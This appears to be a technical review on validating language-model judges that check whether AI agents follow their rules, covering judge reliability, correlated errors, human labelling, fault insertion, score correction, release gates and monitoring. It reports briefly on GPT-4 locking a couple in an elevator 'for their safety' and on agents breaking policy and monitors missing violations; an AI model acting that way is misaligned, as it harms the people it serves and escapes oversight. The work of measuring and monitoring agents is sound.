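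Asking the author takes a person's time, but it is the only remedy in which someone with authority over the rule decides what it means. The checker can limit its questions to cases on which its judges disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar content-moderation system, which judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case back to the policy's writers if the verdicts differ. The checker could search the rule list for conflicts before any run, since *ConInstruct* (2025) found that language models, particularly proprietary ones, are good at detecting contradictory constraints. The author's answers should go into the rule list with the cases that prompted them, so that later judges can follow them as precedents. None of these studies measured how much an author's answers improve a checker's verdicts.

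Ranking rules by priority settles conflicts between them but doesn't define vague words such as "harm". He et al. put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which rank avoiding harm to humans above obeying them, and obeying them above self-protection. When told that there was a deadly virus outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator for their own safety.

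If the rules don't state their priorities, the judge has to invent them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares several ways of combining the same principles into one decision, such as taking a majority vote, following the most accurate principle that applies, or leaving it to a model. The methods agreed only 73% of the time. Dong and colleagues stress that this disagreement doesn't make any method wrong, because the written principles don't specify how to combine them. Deciding which rule takes priority in every pair of AgentPex's 104 airline rules would take 5,356 decisions, so sorting the rules into a few priority levels is more realistic.

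Labelling how binding each rule is takes less effort. *Imperative Interference* (2026) uses a version of Claude Code's system prompt divided into 56 blocks, each labelled as a mandate, a prohibition, guidance or information. An extractor could propose such labels and the developer could correct them.

An "undetermined" verdict is easy to add, but a judge may overuse it on hard cases. In Kawarada and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 mini referred 79.8% of cases to a superior when there was no added pressure. The verdict also has to be kept separate from "not applicable" and from missing evidence, because the developer needs to respond differently to each. Zhang and colleagues gave their judges an "ambiguous" option but counted it together with non-compliance, which hides how often the specification was the problem.

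Reporting the spread of verdicts across readings keeps the most information but costs the most. Checking 5,000 conversations a day with AgentPex would cost about $95, so judging them all under twelve readings could cost about $1,140 a day. This would fall to about $380 with four readings, which He and colleagues found often captured most of the variation among their twelve. The checker also has to repeat each reading a few times to distinguish ambiguity in the rule from inconsistency in the judge, whose verdict can change even under the same reading.

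When a rule is ambiguous, checking runs against two readings of it is often enough. Suppose 80 of 100 refund runs pass on both readings of "confirmation", 5 fail on both, and 15 pass only if the customer's opening request counts as confirmation. The developer can then report 80% compliance on the strict reading and 95% on the loose one, and can examine the 15 runs where the results differ before choosing a reading.

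## How can the checker itself be validated?

A developer can easily test a checker's reliability, meaning its consistency under the same conditions, by running it twice on the same traces and counting the verdicts that change. Validity is whether the checker detects what it should, in this case broken rules. A judge that passed every run would be perfectly reliable but would never find a violation. Im's judge came close to this, repeating 98.2% of its verdicts but passing nearly every forbidden write. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) draws the same distinction for judges of regulatory compliance and measures validity separately, on 49 annotated cases.

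Reliability still matters, because a verdict that changes between runs can't be right both times. But when violations are rare, high overall agreement between runs can hide a lot of instability. *CompOrca* (2026) ran one compliance judge five times on a chatbot training dataset. Any two passes agreed on about 98% of the examples. Each pass flagged about 3% of them, but only 1.3% were flagged in all five, so more than half of the flags from any one pass were missing from at least one other. Developers should therefore also measure how many flags recur when the check is repeated.

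Repeated runs on a single day can also miss the effects of changes in the software that runs the model. When Mohammadi gave the same prompt to the same 14-billion-parameter judge under two versions of that software, 111 of 400 verdicts changed.

### When two checkers agree

Comparing the checker with a second one is easy, but agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy if they tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how this happens in question answering, where a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Two judges of the refund agent could likewise both count a customer's opening request as confirmation when the developer meant something stricter.

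In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of two small judges had a correlation of 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Larger models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers and measured ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. The number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as n correlated ones is

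n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Their main set of ten judges consisted of five small open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. Choosing models from different companies didn't help. Frontier and small open models shared few errors, though the small models made many more errors overall.

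This weakens the case for a second judge. If each judge has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and 2% of cases are violations, counting only the cases both judges flag raises precision from 27% to 87%, provided their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.56, both would flag 2.9% of compliant cases (0.05² + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95) instead of 0.25%, and precision would reach only 38%. The correlation may differ for compliance verdicts, so a developer would have to measure it.

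Disagreement between checkers doesn't show which one is right either. In *CompOrca*, a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with only 19.5% of a sample of flags that the first judge had raised in all five passes. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash found only 8.7% of the violations in 450 examples labelled by people, so the low agreement doesn't mean the first judge was too strict.

### Labels from people

In the standard design, two people label the same cases independently. For a compliance checker, each label should cover one rule in one run, because a single label for the whole run can't show which rule the checker misjudged. The annotators need the same options as the checker, including "not applicable" and "undetermined", and should note the step that supports each answer.

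The annotators shouldn't see the checker's verdict, because it may influence them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) hid both the judge's verdict and the agent's identity from the annotator, and allowed the answer "can't tell".

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, show why an agreement rate alone is not enough. They gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong numbers, and a program labelled whether each agent had re-checked a result. One of the researchers then reviewed a selection of runs with the program's labels visible, which makes agreement more likely. The 81 comparable labels are as follows.

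| | Reviewer saw a re-check | Reviewer saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Program reported a re-check | 4 | 12 |
| Program reported none | 2 | 63 |

The program and the reviewer agreed on whether the agent had re-checked its work in 67 of 81 runs, or 83%. A program that never reported a re-check would have agreed in 75, or 93%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.29. This low value indicates a problem but doesn't identify the type of error. Of the program's 16 reports of a re-check, 12 were wrong, a precision of 25%. All 12 errors occurred because the program counted any repeated calculator call as a re-check, even from an agent stuck in a loop. Results should therefore include both kappa and the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

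Agreement between the annotators helps locate the problem. When two people labelled 40 random runs for Adeniji and colleagues without seeing any other labels, their kappa with each other was also 0.29, so it was unclear what counted as a re-check. *PROBE*'s annotators reached 0.985 with each other, while the judge reached 0.08 against their shared labels, which points to the judge as the problem. However, the annotators were authors of the paper, so they may have shared an understanding that the policy text didn't contain.

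The annotators should discuss their disagreements and settle on a final label, but report the kappa from before the discussion. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, followed this order for 931 runs by agents operating phones. Pairs of annotators initially agreed on 88.4% of the labels for whether the agent had succeeded. Leaving out disputed cases can make a judge look more accurate, because those cases are probably the hard ones. *Hippo* (2026) left out six of 200 runs, and its judge was right on 183 of the other 194, or 94.3%. Counting all six as errors would lower that to 91.5%.

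People also misread rules. In the overeagerness study, one judge and the annotator disagreed on three of ten runs, and the researchers concluded that the annotator had misinterpreted the instructions. They may be right, but re-examining only the labels that conflict with the judge's corrects only the human errors that lower its measured accuracy. Researchers should also re-examine some labels that match the judge's.

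After correcting the checker, the developer needs new labelled runs to test it. When Adeniji and colleagues revised a program that labelled whether a wrong tool result mattered to the answer, its agreement with the reviewer rose from 14 of 18 runs to all 18. They had used the same runs to find the program's mistakes, so they treat the perfect score as an upper bound.

### Why reading only the flagged cases isn't enough

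Reading only the cases the checker flags saves time and measures precision, but it can't measure recall because any violations the checker missed are in the cases nobody read. Sharma and colleagues examined 13 AgentPex evaluations that reported a violation and two that reported none. Even if both compliant verdicts were right, a sample of two is compatible with up to 84% of compliant verdicts being wrong.

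Suppose the refund agent issues 1,000 refunds and the checker flags 40 of them for a missing confirmation. Two people read all 40 and find 30 real violations, so the checker's precision is 75%. They also read a random 100 of the other 960 and find two violations. At that rate, the checker missed about 19 violations among the 960, and its recall is about 61% (30 of 49). But two in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, or between 2 and 68 missed violations, so the recall could be anywhere from 31% to 93%. Narrowing this range requires reading more of the unflagged cases.

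A checker can agree with a human annotator on almost every case and still miss many of the bad ones. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) audited a language model that accepted or rejected judges' explanations. An annotator read all 78 explanations the model had rejected and 42 of the 622 it had accepted, and agreed with 68 of the rejections and all 42 acceptances. Weighted by the number of explanations the model accepted and rejected, the agreement is 98.6%. But finding no errors in a sample of 42 is compatible with an error rate of up to 8.4% among the accepted explanations, or about 52 bad explanations out of 622. At that rate, the model would have caught only 68 of 120 bad explanations, or 57%.

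The unflagged sample must be random to support such estimates. Annotators can also read borderline cases, which are likely to contain more mistakes, but they should analyse them separately. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), two auditors checked labels that an AI agent had assigned to software records. They reviewed the agent's low-confidence records, but used only a random sample of 293 to estimate its error rate on the records they hadn't read. In that sample they removed 30 wrong labels and added 136 missing ones. An audit of only the labels the agent had assigned couldn't have found the missing ones.

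### Inserting faults into correct runs

When violations are rare, even a large random sample contains few of them. If agents break a rule in 2% of cases, annotators would have to read about 7,000 cases to find 140. A developer can create violations instead, as CompliBench did by altering the agent's guidelines. Software engineers have used this idea for about fifty years in mutation testing, where they put known bugs into a program and count how many its tests catch.

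Mohammadi's trajectory-judge, the test with the simulated support desk, creates each faulty run in four steps:

1. A script handles a request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies.
2. A program makes one edit at a known step, such as deleting the eligibility check.
3. The program replays the edited calls, so the tools return whatever they would have returned to an agent that made that mistake.
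4. The program records the fault's type and position, whether the right refund or escalation still happened, and whether the reply changed.

The support desk has to allow mistakes for this to work, so its refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility. If the tool blocked unchecked refunds, the program could not produce a run that contained one.

The test set has 400 runs, 100 of them correct and 50 with each of six faults. The table gives Qwen2.5 14B's flag rate for each fault and its paired discrimination. Paired discrimination covers only the pairs where the model judged both the faulty run and the correct original. The model either saw only the request and final reply or had to check every step of the run.

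| Inserted fault | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: paired | Every step: flagged | Every step: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
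| Stops before a refund or escalation | 100% | +66 | 96% | +96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +16 | 18% | +18 |
| Correct runs | 33% | – | 0% | – |

On the first four faults, which leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge's recall depended on the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct escalations for expired, non-refundable or mismatched orders. The two faults with recall above 70% occur only when a refund is due, which is when the judge flagged replies most often. From recall alone, the judge would have seemed good at detecting unauthorised refunds.

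A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs (99% recall) when told to check each step, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs. Its paired discrimination was slightly below zero.

Both models are small by current standards, and a stronger judge might catch the invented promises that Qwen2.5 14B mostly missed. More generally, inserted faults may not resemble the ones agents commit. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests as the agent. A rule-based program found faults in 13 runs, all because the agent stopped too early. In a later set of tests, the judge that was told to check each step caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops but only 6 of these 13. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. The inserted early stops always ended with a holding message, which is easier to recognise as unfinished.

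Scripted correct runs can be just as misleading about false alarms. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that required the script's exact order of calls. The rule caught all 50 redundant order lookups and raised no false alarms on the 100 scripted runs. But on the agent's own runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the other rules had passed, mostly because the agent escalated more than once. Developers should therefore also measure false alarms on real conversations.

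### Changing the rule instead of the run

Another test requires no violation labels. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, kept each agent run the same and rewrote the safety policy that the judge applied to it. Some rewrites changed only the wording, for example from "must not" to "is prohibited from", and three people checked that the meaning was the same. These rewrites should change no more verdicts than rerunning the judge with the original policy does. Other rewrites made a strict policy lenient, which should turn some "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones but not the reverse.

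One study tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 as judges. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction, so the judges were clearly using the policy. But rewrites that preserved the policy's meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the judge was rerun on the same policy. For three of the four judges, the rewrite that changed the most verdicts moved exceptions from the middle of the policy into a section at the front. With GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrites changed no more verdicts than reruns did.

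For the refund agent, a developer could rewrite "Be concise unless the customer is upset" as "Unless the customer is upset, be concise" and see whether any verdicts change. A judge that ignored the rule entirely would pass this test, so it also has to pass tests in which the rule's meaning changes and the verdict should change too. Passing both kinds of test doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because a judge could respond sensibly to every rewrite and still overlook the same tool call each time.

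### How many runs are enough?

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate isn't necessarily zero. If a judge raises none in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

or roughly 3.7 divided by n. For 100 runs this is 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs are faulty, the judge's precision is 100% at the observed rate but 55% at the upper end of the interval. The table extends the calculation to larger tests and rarer faults, using the judge's overall recall of 86%.

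| Share of runs with a fault | No false alarms in 100 runs | No false alarms in 400 runs | No false alarms in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 83% | 92% |
| 2% | 33% | 66% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 11% | 32% | 54% |

Each figure is the precision if the false-alarm rate is at the top of its interval. A developer needs about 370 correct runs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%. A checker with 104 rules needs a rate of one in 2,000, and showing that would take about 7,400 correct cases for each rule. Few developers will do this for rules that need human labels. Developers can instead test a handful of important rules thoroughly and have a person read the flags on the rest.

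The precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of real violations in the test. *PROBE*'s judge caught 38 of 42 violations, and the 95% interval for its recall runs from 78% to 96%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side of 90% would take about 140 violations.

These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had a model judge 54 answers, but these came from three models responding to the same 18 test items. After grouping the answers by item, Reynolds found that for four of the six kinds of label, the judge couldn't be distinguished from one that always gave the same answer. Similarly, Trajectory-judge's 50 invented promises use only four different sentences. The step-checking judge caught the sentence about a voucher in all eight runs that used it, but caught the other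 three in only one of 42 runs. A hundred refund conversations generated from five customer scripts may also contain much less information than conversations with a hundred different customers.

### Validating the refund agent's checker

A developer should test extraction, judging and the whole checker separately, because a single accuracy figure can't show which part needs fixing.

**Extraction.** Two people list the prompt's rules without seeing the extracted list, then agree on a reference list. They compare the two lists to find rules the extractor missed and rules it added, and check each rule's requirement, triggers and exceptions. The refund agent's prompt has only seven rules after splitting, so they can compare all of them and correct the list by hand. If the extractor will also handle other prompts, seven rules are far too few to judge it, because seven correct out of seven is compatible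 with a true rate of 59%. The developer can then add more prompts and make known edits to them. For instance, adding "except for refunds under $10" to the confirmation rule should add that exception to the extracted rule and leave the others unchanged.

To test the judge, the developer gives it the corrected list, so extraction errors can't affect the result. Rules 1, 2a and 2b don't need a judge, and ordinary software tests can cover the programs that check them. For the other four rules, the developer takes correct runs and makes one edit at a time.

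| Rule | Edit that should cause a failure | Edit that should not |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Confirmation | The customer's "yes" becomes "how long would that take?" | "Yes" becomes "go ahead" |
| 4. Calculator | Delete the calculator call behind a stated total | The agent repeats a price from get_order |
| 5. No subjective comments | Add "those are our prettiest mugs" | Add "the money will go to your card" |
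| 6. Concise unless upset | Lengthen a reply to a calm customer | Lengthen a reply to an upset customer |

The edits in the last column test whether the judge flags changes that break no rule. The developer should vary the wording, include customers from many scripts, and report recall, false-alarm rate and paired discrimination for each rule. Some faults should copy violations from real conversations, because program-generated faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

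To validate the whole checker, the developer runs it on recorded conversations, using the rule list and judge they intend to deploy. For each rule, two annotators read the flagged cases (or a random sample, if there are too many to read) and a random sample of the unflagged ones, including those the checker marked "not applicable". The annotators don't see the checker's verdicts. They work from the system prompt and the developer's written clarifications, because if they used the extracted list they would repeat any mistakes in it.

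For every wrong verdict, the annotators then record whether the cause was the list, the judge or an unclear rule. Suppose the judge catches 95% of inserted confirmation violations but the whole checker catches only 60% of real ones. The extractor may have narrowed the rule, in which case the developer should correct the list. Or real customers may give vaguer answers than those in the edited conversations, in which case the developer should add vaguer answers to the judging test. The developer should use half of the labelled conversations to make such changes and report the results from the other half. If the agent's model changes later, its violations may change too, so the developer will need to label a new sample.

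## Can compliance scores be used to compare, release or train agents?

A developer who has validated a checker on one version of the refund agent will soon want to run it on the next. If the new version scores three points higher, it may be breaking fewer rules, or the checker may just be making different mistakes because the new version writes differently.

### How judging errors change a comparison

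The cases that a judge flags are the real violations it catches plus the compliant cases it flags by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. An agent that breaks a rule in 20% of cases has an observed rate of 34% (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), and an agent that breaks it in 30% has an observed rate of 41%, so a real gap of ten points shrinks to seven. If the judge has the same error rates for both agents, the observed gap equals the real gap times the difference between recall and false-alarm rate, here 0.7. Small differences become harder to detect, but the better agent still has the lower observed rate. PROBE's judge, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 73%, would shrink a ten-point gap to less than two.

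A developer who knows both error rates can undo this by solving the equation for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the first agent, this gives (0.34 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.2, the correct 20%.

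Now suppose a new version of that agent also breaks the rule in 20% of cases, but its longer, warmer messages raise the judge's false-alarm rate to 0.3. Its observed violation rate is 42%, and correcting this with the old error rates gives 31%. The two versions comply equally well, yet the new one looks eight points worse before the correction and eleven points worse after it, because the correction divides the gap caused by the judge's mistakes by 0.7. If the new version broke the rule in only 15% of cases, it would comply better than the old one but still have a higher observed violation rate, at 39% compared with 34%.

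*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that a correction for judge error can be reused for another model only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and that the corrected result becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-alarm rate. Measuring the error rates separately for each agent avoids the first problem but needs many labels. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting two test conditions separately reduced the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2. Once the calculation included the uncertainty in the error rates, the interval for that difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the data couldn't show which condition had the higher rate.

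### Successive versions of real agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how much judges' errors depend on the agent. The main data are code changes that 35 public configurations of a coding agent wrote for 250 software issues. Running each project's tests shows whether a change works. Before seeing any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) assessed nearly all the changes, giving 60 comparisons across the 20 pairs. An outage cut short the assessments by a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5. The judges decided whether a change solved the issue, not whether the agent followed its rules, but the same arithmetic applies to compliance scores.

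On the same issues, all three judges accepted failed changes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern, though on the same 250 issues. The cause is unclear. Li tested whether judges accept more failed changes when they see the agent's closing message, but adding it changed the acceptance rate for failures by less than 1.5 percentage points on average.

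The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well but were less reliable on the close pairs. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge found a statistically clear improvement that the tests did not establish, and in three it missed one that they did. For example, a high-effort configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.4 points below its predecessor on the tests, but the judge GPT-6 Sol put it 9.6 points above. No judge confidently reversed a difference that the tests had clearly established. Errors that depend on the agent don't explain every wrong decision. In Li's simulations, judges whose errors did not depend on the agent disagreed with the tests in about 33% of comparisons, more than the 18% observed.

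Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates from the old version made comparisons much less accurate. The average error in the measured difference between versions rose from 3.8 points to 19.5, and the correction increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The judges' median values for recall minus false-alarm rate were only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied other errors by roughly three to five. Sampling noise, which the correction also multiplies, explains some of the increase, but for the simulated judges the error grew only about 1.5 to 1.7 times. The increase also varied by judge. For Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose from 3.5 points to 5.2 on the changes it assessed before the outage.

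### A habit that the policy forbids and the reward ignores

Li also gave four judges 1,240 conversations from the original τ-bench, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each attempted 155 airline and retail tasks four times. On the retail tasks, Claude succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%, as measured by the benchmark's reward. Three judges also put Claude ahead, but by a wider margin. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 24.1.

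The likely cause is the policy's rule against writing text alongside a tool call, which the reward does not take into account. Claude broke this rule in every conversation in Li's data, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also broke it constantly in AgentPex's test.

GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations, and about 111 of its explanations cited this rule. The success rates imply that Claude had about 391 successes and GPT-4o about 348, so GPT-6 Sol rejected 90% of Claude's and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted those 111 conversations, it would have rejected 61% of Claude's successes, a smaller share than for GPT-4o. The rule could therefore account for the whole reversal, though this estimate may overstate the rule's effect because some of those conversations may have had other faults.

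The reward was wrong about whether Claude complied. GPT-6 Sol was right to object, because its prompt told it to pass a conversation only if the agent had followed the policy, and Claude had not. However, the reward is the better guide to whether the customers got what they were entitled to. Li argues that the developer has to choose between compliance and customer outcomes as the standard before calibrating a judge, since calibration can only bring verdicts closer to the labels' standard.

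But GPT-6 Sol didn't apply the stricter standard evenly. Its explanations for rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations never cited the rule, although many of those conversations broke it. It may have detected the breaches only in Claude, which averaged 7.4 per successful retail conversation against GPT-4o's 0.5. It also rejected most of GPT-4o's successes for other reasons, so its verdicts as a whole are poor evidence about compliance. A program that counted mixed messages would have treated both agents alike. A developer could then compare that count with the success rates and decide whether nine more successes per hundred conversations are worth the extra breaches.

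### Following a rule or happening to comply

AgentPex found no mixed messages from o4-mini. That model may have obeyed the rule, or it may not produce such messages even without the rule. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to separate these two explanations for coding agents. They gave 12 models 60 programming tasks, three times each, with 25 to 35 rules per task. The rules appeared in the places a coding agent normally reads, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and project files. The 2,160 runs produced verdicts on 256 different rules.

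The researchers ran tasks on nine models with the target rule left out, to see what the models do by default. They called a rule "against-prior" if at least five of the nine models acted contrary to it. An agent that follows such a rule probably does so because it was told to. Against-prior accuracy is the share of these rules that an agent follows when given them.

| Model | Accuracy on all rules | Against-prior accuracy |
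|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on the against-prior rules, which oppose their defaults, than they did overall. These rules supply about half of all verdicts, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is about twice as large, roughly 12 points on average. The models still followed about 72% of the against-prior rules, so most of this compliance was probably not coincidence. Part of the gap may arise because the against-prior rules are harder in other ways. The labels are also imperfect. Only 44% of the against-prior verdicts concern rules labelled using the experiment with missing rules, and most of the others rely on the researchers'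 earlier labels.

A language model judge, GPT-5.2, took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, voting three times on each rule. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample, the two judges agreed on only 62% of 116 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.16, and the agents' pass rates moved by between −40 and +33 points. Much of that movement is noise, because each agent had only about ten verdicts, but it is large compared with the 14 points that separate the best and worst models in the whole benchmark. Huang and colleagues don't rely on the exact ranking, and their intervals don't separate any two neighbouring models. The drop on against-prior rules is better supported, because it also appears for all 12 models in the verdicts that needed no judge, where it averages 13 points.

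Customers benefit equally whether an agent complies because of a rule or would have behaved the same way without it. The difference matters when a developer wants to predict whether the agent will follow a new rule, or whether a different model will follow the existing ones. To test this for the refund agent, the developer can delete the rule against subjective comments and run the agent again with the same simulated customers. If it still makes no such comments, its perfect score on that rule is no evidence that it follows instructions.

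### Comparing agents

A fair comparison needs the same customers, the same rule list and the same version of the judge for both agents. If a new version of an agent has an edited prompt, the developer should compare only the rules that both prompts contain, because splitting or adding rules changes the score even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Somebody also has to label runs from both agents, and when the agents are close, the choice of labels can decide which one ranks first. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), Claude ranked first among four web agents under experts' labels, while GPT-4o ranked first under GPT-4o mini's labels.

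Li recommends drawing a random sample of tasks, labelling both agents' runs on each, and using the judge only to refine the result:

estimated difference = labelled difference + w × (judged difference on all tasks − judged difference on the sample)

Suppose people label 100 of 1,000 tasks and find that the new refund agent breaks a rule 4 percentage points less often. The judge's labels show an improvement of 6 points on those 100 tasks and 9 points on all 1,000. With a weight w of 0.5, the estimate is 4 + 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 5.5 points. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge makes different errors on each agent, because on average those errors affect the sample and the full set equally and cancel out. The PPI++ method chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

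The judge saves few labels. In Li's coding data, it narrowed the interval estimated from 80 labelled tasks by only about 5%. If two versions differ by five points overall and get different results on a quarter of tasks, detecting the gap within a fixed set of 300 tasks takes about 217 labelled tasks without a judge and 202 with a fairly good one. To show that the gap also holds for future customers, a developer would need about 778 labelled tasks without the judge and 613 with it. For close versions, the judge is more useful for choosing which comparisons humans should label.

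### Gating a release

A release gate is an automatic test that a new version must pass before customers get it. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested a common design in which simulated customers talk to each candidate, a judge scores the transcripts and the higher-scoring candidate wins. The study ran 25 configurations of 14 models on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the main judge. The judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by the benchmark's reward. The judge picked the lower-reward agent in under 1% of pairs whose rewards were far apart, but in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than ten points. The 95% interval for the latter figure is wide, about 12% to 50%.

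Most releases resemble the version they replace, so we can learn little about them from the 0.94. The gate is better suited to catching large failures, and it separated deliberately degraded agents from working ones. Bodhwani and colleagues also found that recalibrating the judge on some agents did not carry over to others, and they advise repeating the audit whenever the configuration changes. Customer satisfaction is no substitute for the audit. A panel of people rated some conversations satisfactory, but 57.5% of those had failed the customer's task, nearly the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample.

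A compliance gate needs a short list of rules that can block a release, each with a violation limit set before the test. A gate that blocked on any violation of AgentPex's 104 airline rules would reject nearly every version. For the refund agent, the blocking rules might be the ones on identity and confirmation. High recall matters more than avoiding false alarms, because a person can read every flag from a test of a few hundred conversations, while a missed violation reaches customers.

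The developer also has to check that the judge's verdicts affect the gate's decisions. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. The judge had detected many problems of this kind. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or shopping carts. It could score only intent, personalisation and the brand's tone of voice, so it filed 113 of the notes under tone. The gate ignored those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or didn't pass a fixed check.

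The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help with such a gate. If the observed rate and the false-alarm rate are both zero, the formula returns zero for any recall above zero, however many defects the gate has missed. A simple test is to give the gate a run with a known violation, such as a refund without an identity check, and see whether it blocks the release.

### Continuous monitoring

Sharma and colleagues intend AgentPex for continuous monitoring of deployed agents, where false alarms become the main problem. If the refund agent breaks a rule in 2% of 5,000 conversations a day, a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate raises 335 flags a day, of which 245 are false. At three minutes per flag, reading a day's flags for this one rule takes almost 17 hours.

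Computer security teams have had this problem for decades. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Real attacks caused 0.01% of them, and another 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate business explanation. Compliance checkers also produce this second kind of alert, for example when the refund agent adds two prices correctly without using the calculator. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts that nobody investigates, and a developer can easily track that share.

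Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranked a random attacked run above a random normal one 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacks, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. Its precision was 11.7% when all the normal runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. Developers should therefore measure false alerts on the mix of conversations their service receives.

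*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends fixing a false-alarm budget first and then choosing the threshold that catches the most violations within it. The developer has to state whether the budget applies to each message, conversation or day. Even when the overall rate is within budget, one group, such as conversations with upset customers, can have far more false alarms than the rest. A judge that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to adjust, but the developer could run it several times and send a flag to a person only if the verdicts agree.

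Tracking a violation rate over time, unlike finding individual violations, requires a random sample of conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when violations are rare, most of the error comes from false alarms rather than missed violations. If the true rate is 0.5%, a judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 1.4% of conversations. If its false-alarm rate rises to 1.5%, perhaps because customers start asking about a new product, it flags about 1.9% although the agent hasn't changed. The system in that paper responds to a sudden rise by labelling the same sample again and sending the most influential flags to experts.

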